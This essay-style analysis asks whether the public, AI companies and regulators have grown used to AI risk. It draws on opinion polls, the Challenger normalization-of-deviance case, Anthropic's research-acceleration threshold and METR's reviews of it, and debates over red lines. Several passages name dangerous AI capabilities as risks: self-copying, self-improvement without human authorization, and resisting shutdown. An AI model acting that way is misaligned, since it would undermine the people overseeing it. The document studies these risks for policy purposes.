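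Most claims about muted reactions, including Lovely's about o3, are based on a writer's impression of the headlines. A better test would count the stories about each major release in a fixed set of newspapers, and separate those about danger from those about products or share prices. If shifting reference points alone explained the muted reactions, the number of stories about danger should fall as releases become more frequent, even when a model brings a new kind of threat. The reaction to Mythos suggests that it wouldn't, though one model isn't enough to be sure. The count would also measure only what editors chose to print, and readers may have become more or less worried without any change in the headlines.

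## Has the public become less worried as AI has improved?

Americans are more worried about AI than they were in 2021, and nearly all of the increase came in the first months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) compiles the best evidence, which comes from a question that pollsters have asked six times. Respondents say whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally.

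| Survey | More concerned | Both equally | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points (Pew Research Center, 2026). The 2021 question described AI as computer programs that learn to do human tasks, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. The rise from 38% to 52% came later, between surveys that used the same wording.

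Since the summer of 2023, concern has hardly moved, while the best time horizon has gone from about five minutes to as much as 27 hours. If people's alarm faded as they got used to AI, concern should have fallen, so its stability counts against the four-step argument. This evidence isn't decisive, because alarm can also level off among people who adapt to steady progress, as in the worked example above. The question also doesn't distinguish mild from severe concern, so someone who was mildly uneasy in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times.

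Evidence of normalization would be a fall in concern on an unchanged survey question as AI improves. It would be stronger if concern fell most among the people who have seen the most of AI. For questions about a prohibition, the evidence would be falling support for it. Steady levels of concern can't settle whether normalization has happened.

### Where worry did fall

In one series of surveys, Americans' concern that AI would cause human extinction fell for a while, even as AI improved. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov asked 1,989 adults the same question that November, the figure was 43%. By late 2024 it was 36% in a survey of 1,110 adults with matching wording, which MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reported.

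Worry then rose again. YouGov (2025) reported 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June, though a six-point rise is close to the smallest that two polls of about 1,100 people can detect. Over the same months, the share of Americans who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 40% to 47%. The earlier fall may have been normalization. But famous scientists began warning of extinction in spring 2023, and once those warnings left the news, people may have worried less because they thought about the danger less often, without coming to see it as ordinary.

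Concern fell more slowly among people aged 50 to 64 in Pew's surveys. The share who were more concerned than excited was 59% in 2023, then 56%, 52% and, in 2026, 47%. The share who were more excited barely changed, from 7% to 8%, so most of the movement was toward feeling both equally. This looks a lot like people getting used to AI, but it is only one of four age groups, and concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% to 55%. In a separate Gallup (2026) series, the share of under-30s who think AI does more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Young adults use AI more than older people do, so if familiarity reduced worry, their concern should have fallen first.

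Workers also became less pessimistic about their own industries. The share who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, according to YouGov's 2025 article. The share worried about losing their own job or hours stayed at about 35%.

Our World in Data warns that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare, so the answer depends heavily on these few survey series. The national figures show only one decline in worry of the kind normalization would predict, and it later reversed.

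### People who use AI every day

The Annenberg Public Policy Center, at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) breaks down the answers by how often people had used AI in the past month. These are the summer figures:

| AI use in the past month | Expect a negative impact on the US | Think government has regulated AI too little |
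|---|---|---|
| Never | 54% | 71% |
| Up to a few times | 40% | 70% |
| Many times or almost daily | 29% | 63% |

Heavy users are much less pessimistic about AI than non-users, but nearly two thirds of them still want more regulation. The two groups are 25 points apart on what they expect AI to do, but only 8 points apart on how the government should respond.

The table can't show that using AI makes people calmer, because people who like AI use it more. Between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, the share of adults who hadn't used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. Non-users became more negative (46% to 54%) and heavy users less negative (34% to 29%). If some disenchanted users stopped using AI, non-users would look more negative and the remaining users calmer, even if nobody had changed their mind. The groups are also small enough that chance could explain much of the change.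 Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people both times, so it could check whether those who took up AI became less worried, but its report doesn't break down the changes that way.

The pattern reverses for concern about extinction. In an undated poll, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Perhaps people who think AI is powerful are more prone to both optimism and fear about it.

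More people use AI than before, at least over periods longer than Annenberg's four months. About half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 72% had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. Yet fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on a loan, a job, parole or priority for a medical procedure, and about half wouldn't let it be used in such decisions at all. There are no earlier figures to compare these with, but they suggest that the public is still wary of AI.

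### Worried about what?

Much of this worry isn't about how capable AI is. Pew's question is about AI in daily life, which could make people think of anything from a bank's chatbot to a fake video. Annenberg asked what impact people expected AI to have in thirteen areas, asking about six in summer and seven in spring. People were most negative about personal privacy, where 69% expected a negative impact and 6% a positive one, followed by children's safety online (61% and 11%) and jobs (58% and 12%). Medical research was the only area where more people expected good than harm.

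The largest change in Annenberg's data was in opposition to new data centers in people's own area, which rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, with a 95% confidence interval for the change of 7 to 17 points. Expectations about AI's impact on the country hardly moved in that time. The rise in opposition had little to do with what models can do, since residents may object to a data center however capable its models are.

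Worry about jobs is harder to classify. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next twenty years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. A model has to be good at a job to replace the person doing it, so this worry should grow as models improve. But retraining or a basic income could address it without a ban on superintelligence.

Party politics also accounts for some of the trend. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives feared that AI would wipe out humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both groups lived through the same releases, so capability alone can't explain why only liberals became more worried. They may be reacting partly to a Republican president who opposes strict regulation. The 19-point rise among liberals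 therefore doesn't measure how impressive the models had become, and the flat figure among conservatives doesn't show that they had got used to AI.

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents had to choose which concerned them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to do harm while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Still, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The pollsters interviewed people in September, just after prominent warnings about rogue agents, so some of that concern may not last.

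The level of fear about extinction also depends heavily on how the question is asked. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers a poll in which about two thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. But when pollsters for the magazine The Argument asked voters in late May and early June whether extinction from AI was likely, only 27% thought so. Some opinions may have changed over the summer, but people can also be concerned about something they consider unlikely.

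### Slow down, pause or ban

Most Americans want AI development to be slower. In February 2026, 63% of respondents in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) answered "too quickly", and in a May poll by YouGov (2026), 71% said "too fast". Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a survey of 2,140 adults from September 24–28, 2026, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%), and 8% said too slowly. The February and September figures are only roughly comparable, because 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure, while nearly everyone in the September poll gave an opinion on the speed.

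People can want AI to slow down without wanting a ban, and support for stopping it depends heavily on what other options a poll offers. In spring 2023, YouGov told Americans that 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69% supported one. The Future of Life Institute (2025) polled 2,000 adults shortly before it published the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025, and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. When Quinnipiac offered four options in September 2026, only 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated.

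The apparent collapse in support across these three numbers may reflect the options each poll offered rather than normalization. Quinnipiac also offered the option of slowing down, which 47% chose, bringing the total who wanted to stop or slow down to 77%. A person who would like AI to slow down may well accept a pause if that is the only proposal offered. In the Future of Life Institute's own poll, nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many people must have backed both that and the pause. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, which is another reason to be careful with its numbers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

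Most people still favor caution when poll questions mention slower development or foreign competition. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to rapid progress "to stay ahead of countries like China". Gallup found that 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% put speed first. Quinnipiac found that 86% wanted independent safety standards, even if they slowed development.

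None of these questions describes the ban in the Statement. Quinnipiac's question covers "powerful AI systems" in general, which includes much more than superintelligence, but it would allow work to resume once somebody could evaluate safety, a much easier condition to meet than broad scientific consensus. Someone who chose "slow down" might still want superintelligence prohibited. To find out whether support for the ban is eroding, a pollster would have to read people the Statement's definition and both its conditions, and repeat the question every year in the same words.

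The polls are more relevant to the Statement's condition of "strong public buy-in". If people were consenting out of habit, few would still want to stop or slow down, but 77% do. Resistance could weaken in another way, though. A majority in the Future of Life Institute's poll expected superhuman AI to be developed anyway, and people who think something is inevitable may stop resisting it even if they still dislike it.

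### Six percent of voters

Most voters who fear extinction from AI don't consider AI a top issue. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters for The Argument, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. 25% of voters expected extinction but didn't rank AI in their top two (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

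About 2% of voters both expected extinction and made AI a top issue. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with about 5% of everyone else, and given the rounding, there may be no difference. Some of the voters who made AI a top issue are presumably thinking of jobs or data centers, and a candidate wouldn't need to mention superintelligence to appeal to them.

It is probably too harsh to say that voters "don't care." Voters who can list only two issues have little room for a danger that may be years away when they also have rent to pay. Even frightened voters need someone to vote for, and in the September survey that Labow reports, 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans.

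Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. As evidence, Jain cites voters' opposition to a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering or manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. Support for a ban is strongest where AI has already arrived, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people were getting used to it. However, other differences between the industries could explain this pattern.

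The 6% would indicate normalization only if the figure had once been higher, and a single poll can't show that. The poll also predates the summer's incident at OpenAI and September's warnings. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that data centers had taken "a prominent role" in major midterm races by October. Low priority is a problem for supporters of a ban whether or not people have become used to AI, because legislators can ignore a view if doing so loses them no votes.

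### What politicians talk about

Nearly all of this evidence is American. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports the same trend in Britain in September 2026, again after a week of public warnings. The trend could be different in countries where people have been more positive about AI.

Politicians are easier to compare because they speak on the record. CeSIA, a French organization that campaigns for AI safety, built a tool called "Politicians on AI" that collects and classifies their statements. It draws on nearly 200,000 public documents, in 11 languages, from 19 countries and international organizations. The number of statements jumped in 2023 and has grown since. About 40% express concern and 20% express optimism. Loss of control over AI is the fourth most discussed risk, and politicians in the United States, China, the European Union, Britain and Japan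 have all raised it.

Officials talk about AI more than they used to, which may suggest that they have not come to see it as ordinary, but they would also talk about it more if it had merely become a bigger part of the economy. The share of statements that express concern in each year would be a better measure, because a total of 40% across all years could hide either a rise or a fall. Politicians can also express concern without committing to much, as voters can when they answer a poll. Officials in China, Britain, France and the Netherlands mention international cooperation most. It is mentioned much less in the United States, where many of the companies that a ban would have to stop are based.

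## How do AI companies and regulators come to accept what they once ruled out?

Public worry about AI has persisted since 2023, but companies and regulators can still relax their own limits. The best-known account of how this happens comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas. The designers expected no erosion of the rings, but engineers found some after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, and again after later ones, and recorded it openly. Because every shuttle came home, NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol gradually came to regard some erosion as an acceptable risk. On the evening of January 27, 1986, with a freezing night forecast, Thiokol's engineers argued in an emergency teleconference against launching the next morning. Engineers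 had once had to show that a flight was safe, but now they had to show that it was unsafe, which they couldn't do with the data they had. Managers overruled them. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven astronauts died.

Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. The managers in her account believed the launch was safe. She contrasted them with "amoral calculators", who knowingly break a safety rule because the benefits seem to outweigh the drawbacks. An AI company that drops a limit could be doing either. If its managers think the breach is harmless, an outside review might change their minds, but if they have calculated that a rival will go ahead anyway, stopping them would take a rule that binds the rival too.

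### From O-rings to AI laboratories

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Emilio Barkett and colleagues argue that AI laboratories are prone to the same drift. They take four mechanisms from research on industrial disasters: production pressure, false assurance from prior success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight.

Production pressure makes safety work feel like an obstacle. Boeing modified the old 737 because that was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft, and then relied on a software fix that caused two crashes in 2018 and 2019. AI companies face similar pressure from one another and from the competition between the United States and China.

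Structural secrecy occurs when an ordinary division of labor keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, even though no one is hiding them. Operators at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979, had dealt with small faults informally for years and seldom reported them. Barkett and colleagues see a parallel in the AI safety researchers who have resigned publicly, complaining that products took priority over safety.

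Independent oversight erodes when a regulator comes to trust the company it regulates. Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the 737 MAX on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. AI companies have more freedom than Boeing did, since they set their own safety thresholds, test their own models and decide what to do about the results.

False assurance from prior success is the mechanism closest to the O-ring story. Each model that a company releases without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next. Barkett and colleagues call it logically invalid to infer safety from the absence of disaster, which is a little too strong. Twenty-four shuttle flights had returned safely before *Challenger*. If each had carried a 20% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe returns in a row would have been about 0.5%. If each had carried a 4% chance,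 it would have been about 38%. So the record was good evidence against a 20% risk but poor evidence against a 4% risk, which would still have been unacceptable. A good record is even weaker evidence with AI, because a new model can do things that no earlier model could, while one shuttle flight was much like another.

It's harder to show that any of this is happening. Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and investigators document disasters. They acknowledge that the cases establish "how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure". They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar drift in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. But if nearly every organization under pressure bends its rules and only a few have disasters, then knowing that rules were bent before each disaster doesn't help much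 in predicting the next one. We would also need to study organizations that drifted without a disaster, and they rarely make their records available.

AI companies also differ from NASA in the 1980s in having large teams whose job is to worry about such things, and they sometimes respond to a lapse in the opposite way. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's own document, reports that Anthropic found an eleven-month gap in the filters that are supposed to keep its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. Nothing terrible seems to have happened in those months, but Anthropic still revised its past assessment of the risk for the worse. A company that had normalized such lapses would have taken the lack of harm as proof that the filters mattered less than it had thought.

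Barkett and colleagues suggest a test that researchers could run on public documents. If a company is learning, the changes to its safety policy should follow new information about safety. If it is normalizing, they should follow competitive events, and the wording should become more permissive. This would help, but a company that weakened a limit only because a rival had released something would leave the same trail, even if nobody there had got used to anything. At least four causes can move a limit:

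| Cause | What the people who move the limit believe | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | The breach has turned out to be harmless | Approvals that rest on earlier approvals or on an uneventful record |
| Competition | The danger is real, but holding back alone won't reduce it | Changes soon after a rival's release, and offers to stop if others do |
| Lobbying | The limit costs somebody influential too much | Changes that match what the industry asked for |
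| Better evidence | The limit was in the wrong place | New data that would have justified the change before anyone needed it |

Several of these can contribute to the same decision.

### Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A company whose models help build their successors could advance faster than anyone can check its work, so this threshold is one of those most closely tied to superintelligence. The company's 2026 judgments about it are unusually well documented.

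In February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which did so well on most of the company's automated tests that it could no longer use them to rule out a dangerous level of autonomy. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff, asking whether three months of work on the tools around the model would make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then followed up with those five. According to the company, each of them had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, which brought its final count to 0 of 16.

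Some of the five had given other answers that didn't fit a yes, so it was reasonable to ask them again. But Anthropic didn't describe any similar follow-up with the eleven who had said no, and checking only the alarming answers can lower the count but never raise it. The company had also drawn this sample more widely than previous ones, which had concentrated on the heaviest users of its models. There are good arguments for doing so, but it probably also made a yes less likely. Engineers under time pressure were also using Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it. All of this is public only because Anthropic published it, along with a warning that such assessments would become much more ambiguous.

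In its risk report that month, the company argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR, which had access to some non-public material, wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. By May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version in response.

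By August Anthropic was using a different measure, the speed of research. It told the public that AI was making its work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

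When an estimate is this close to the threshold and this uncertain, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. An estimate of 1.97 isn't nearly good enough if Anthropic has to show that it is below the threshold, but it is a pass if somebody else has to show that Anthropic is above it. The August wording treated it as a pass, which is the closest parallel here to the teleconference before *Challenger*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed its "early warning threshold".

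METR also studied the speed-up itself from August to October. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, and other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, omitting the uncertainty and the restriction to well-specified tasks. Structural secrecy, here with a commercial motive, limits how far outsiders can check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found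 most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up.

On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The policy applies whether the company observes the acceleration or expects it, and Anthropic relied on expectation. Acting before there was clear evidence may have been cautious. It also meant that the company didn't have to concede that any existing model had crossed the threshold, although METR thought the July models might have. If METR was right, the announcement came almost four months after the crossing, long enough for the best time horizon to double at METR's estimated rate.

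This record is mixed evidence of normalization. From February to August, Anthropic kept concluding that it was below the threshold even as its evidence for that got weaker, which is how normalization would look from outside. But the tests had stopped being informative because the models had become too capable for them, and METR, after seeing the private data, agreed that the risk from the July models was low. Anthropic also eventually announced that it had reached the threshold.

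In August, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if a leading lab crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, it would probably change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. In that announcement, Anthropic neither hid the crossing nor explained it away. Mowshowitz also wanted companies to honor thresholds even when they think a crossing shouldn't count, and it's too early to say whether Anthropic will. An early warning threshold only calls for more care, so a company could respect every threshold of this kind and still build superintelligence.

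### Measuring from the last model

Some rules let a standard shift even if everyone follows them and remembers what the standard used to be. One example is a marginal-risk test, which measures how much risk a new model adds to what existing models and tools already pose. This is sensible because if a dangerous recipe is already in a model that anyone can download, holding back another model that contains it protects nobody.

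The problem comes from repeating it. Suppose that a company may release any model that adds no more than 5% to the existing risk. If the risk starts at $R_0$ and every release adds the full 5%, then after $n$ releases it is

$$R_n=R_0\times 1.05^{\,n}$$

After ten releases that each raise the risk by 5%, the risk is 63% higher ($1.05^{10}=1.63$), although every release passed the test. A ceiling fixed at 20% above the starting level would have stopped the fourth release. The marginal test would also have blocked a single model that added 63% at once, so companies have an incentive to divide the same increase into small steps.

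A company can also count its rivals' models as part of the existing risk. If five companies each release a model every two months, and each model adds 5% to the highest risk level so far, ten releases take only four months. Each company made only two of them, so each can truthfully attribute most of the increase to the others.

The fisheries scientists Pauly described also measured each loss from the most recent baseline, but they did so because they had never seen the earlier one. An official who applies a marginal-risk test would approve all ten releases even with a perfect memory, so reminders of how safe things used to be wouldn't change the decision. It would help to add a comparison with a fixed date, such as a cap on the total increase in risk since January 2026.

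A related clause ties a company's safeguards to those of its competitors. In the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised not to deploy very capable models until it had safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It also reserved the right to lower its requirements if another developer released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

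Two companies with this clause couldn't keep lowering each other's safeguards, because neither may go below the other's level. But one careless developer with no such rule could lead all the others to lower their safeguards to just above its own. OpenAI would also be judging only how much risk it adds after the careless model is already out. The company disclosed this response to competition in advance, and it can happen without anyone coming to believe that weak safeguards are normal. The remedy would be to stop the careless developer, which a company can't do but a government might.

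### Europe's postponement

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit, to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Most of these requirements were due to apply on August 2, 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products a year later. Six days before the first date, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force. It delayed the first group by sixteen months, to December 2, 2027, and the second by twelve months, to August 2, 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

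Legislators kept the duties and moved only the dates, and there was a practical reason to wait because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. European businesses had also campaigned for a pause, and the Commission was anxious about falling behind the United States and China. These causes explain the delay better than a regulator getting used to AI does. Lobbying and competition would be enough to explain it even if legislators are as worried about automated hiring as they were when they passed the law.

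The same amendment made the law stricter elsewhere by banning apps that use AI to make fake nude images of people. The ban began to apply on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Its addition shows that legislators were still reacting to new harms from AI. This harm was concrete, and the ban burdened few influential companies, unlike a general duty on employers and banks.

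Normalization could still happen later. If the standards are late again in 2027, officials could point out that nothing terrible happened during the first delay, as NASA's managers could after each flight. A second postponement on those grounds would be much better evidence of normalization than the first. It would still be weak evidence about superintelligence, because the high-risk duties depend on what people use a system for rather than how capable it is.

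### Do ignored lines weaken the next one?

Early in 2026, David Manheim, who works on AI policy, published a list of red lines that he thought the industry had already crossed. One was help with chemical weapons. Companies had promised to set a red line at models that let novices make weapons of mass destruction, but Manheim argued that they had concentrated on biology and quietly dropped chemistry. A second was letting AI act on the internet by itself. Early proposals for red lines had treated this as plainly too dangerous, but companies now sell it as a product. A third was AI's ability to copy itself and keep running without help.

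In each case, Manheim saw the capability arrive in small steps and people argue about whether it counted as what they had ruled out, instead of stopping. The rule against giving AI internet access gave way to access with precautions, some of which users can switch off. Manheim pointed to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents whose owners had given them broad permissions with little supervision. Reuters reported in February that Moltbook had exposed private messages, the email addresses of more than 6,000 owners and over a million credentials.

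Manheim conceded that no clear public measurement shows when AI began to give novices real help with weapons. A critic replied that the hard part of making chemical weapons is getting the materials and the laboratory skill, and cited the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which spent about $30 million on its plant and still had leaks that injured its own technicians. Others thought the equipment for a small attack would cost far less. The inventory also mixes limits that companies set for themselves with limits that outsiders hoped they would respect. Only the first kind can show normalization of deviance in Vaughan's sense, because she described NASA drifting from its own standards. A company that never promised to keep its models off the internet hasn't broken its own standard by connecting them.

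Manheim argued more broadly that every line people draw and then ignore makes the next one less useful. He feared that if an AI-assisted chemical attack killed dozens of people, the public would see one more crossed line, unsurprising by then, when they should see an event far beyond any reasonable limit. He compared this to a town that lowers the "do not drink below this line" sign in its reservoir whenever the water runs short. He wanted people to stop drawing red lines that nobody would enforce, but he didn't oppose red lines in general.

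Karl von Wendt, a German writer, disagreed. Manheim had used his earlier discussion of red lines as an example. Von Wendt answered that past failure doesn't make red lines useless, any more than a murder makes criminal law unnecessary. He also thought he and Manheim were using the term differently. For von Wendt, a red line is a rule about what a developer may do, such as how much computing power to use in training or which safety tests to run first. A developer crosses it by releasing a model that breaks the rule, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Manheim's examples were mostly AI capabilities or events in the world.

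Several of Manheim's lines never met this definition. Capability tends to develop gradually, so people can dispute whether a system has reached a given level, whereas a developer either exceeds a numerical limit on computing power or doesn't. But von Wendt's comparison with criminal law also supports Manheim, because the law against murder remains effective despite violations largely because murderers are arrested. The two ended up with similar views. Von Wendt agreed that lines without enforcement are useless and that too many ignored ones could make people numb, while Manheim agreed that good lines with political force behind them would be valuable.

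Neither offered evidence that ignored lines make people numb. Researchers could test this by telling one group about earlier AI limits that companies had crossed, telling another group nothing, and asking both whether they would support a new limit and whether they would expect it to hold. If Manheim is right, support would be lower in the first group. But hearing about broken promises might also make people want a stricter law, in which case ignored lines would reduce support for voluntary limits and increase support for a prohibition.

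### A deadline at the end of 2026

Red lines that governments agreed on and enforced would answer Manheim's objection. Campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational" and have "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award.

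The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* didn't commit its supporters to any particular line. The organizers' explanatory notes give examples, including bans on AI control of nuclear launches, on AI that can significantly improve itself without explicit human authorization, and on AI that nobody can immediately shut down. The organizers deliberately left out the word "extinction" because they thought it would keep most heads of state from signing. This helped them build a broad coalition, but signatories may have different lines in mind.

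With less than four weeks left, governments haven't reached the agreement. In September 2026, CeSIA and The Future Society, which run the campaign, joined AI Safety Connect in asking governments to "open negotiations". AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) asks them to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, until it can be done safely. It objects that "the companies set, measure, and judge their own limits", and proposes turning those limits into a common threshold that an independent party can verify. The campaign's list of next steps had been more modest than its headline demand, envisaging for the end of 2026 either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by willing countries to launch them.

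Missing a deadline doesn't show that anyone has got used to the danger. If anything, more officials asked for limits in 2026 than before. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines and warned of an existential risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). The same month, more than 27 heads of state and government signed a statement that AI should remain under human control. The main obstacle was the US government, which had never wanted such an agreement. Trump told the General Assembly that his country would reject any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times, 2026, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*).

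The next deadline is for a milder proposal. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, at a summit in Barbados on November 23, urged countries to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year. The next day he told the Security Council that this would mean common baselines for frontier systems, common evaluation methods, and the safeguards the risks require (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Such a framework could contain prohibitions, but it doesn't have to. Guterres hasn't retreated from the Call, since he didn't write it. Still, if governments adopt his framework without any red lines, many people will probably treat the matter as settled.

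### Lines that are meant to move

OpenAI's leaders have become more willing to talk about not building superintelligence, which is the opposite of the kind of drift Vaughan described. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop the creation of superintelligence, since even something like a global surveillance regime might not work. In November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build it than surrender humanity's control over its own future.

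OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* asks AI companies to agree on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains, however, that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI hasn't proposed a level for that threshold, or said who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

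The education technologist Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems unfair, since a limit that loosens only when someone meets a demanding condition can hold for a long time. The *Statement on Superintelligence* is also conditional, but it would require scientists and the public to be convinced. OpenAI has not named anyone outside the companies who would have to be convinced, although it does say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

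Linking the limit to human ability creates a subtler problem, because AI tools can raise that ability. Suppose a rule allows AI to be at most twice as capable as people, and people with AI tools become 20% more capable each year. After five years the limit would be about five times today's human level, without any change in the rule. The limit would rise with AI by design, like the reference points in the earlier worked example. It would be steadier if it were based on the abilities of people without AI assistance, or of people in a given year.

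OpenAI does favor a numerical measure. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who signed the Global Call, proposed using perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported a week before Altman and Brockman's article. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity}=e^{L},\qquad L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

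Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the word (strictly, the word fragment) that actually came next, and $L$ is the loss. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were always choosing among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so an agreed limit would be a minimum perplexity that companies promise not to go below.

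A measure of this kind appeals to anyone worried about shifting baselines, because perplexity on a fixed text doesn't depend on how impressed anyone is, and a score from 2026 will mean the same thing in 2030. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded within days by publishing the company's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss: it misses much of what makes models capable, companies could easily game it, and it would push them toward more reinforcement learning.

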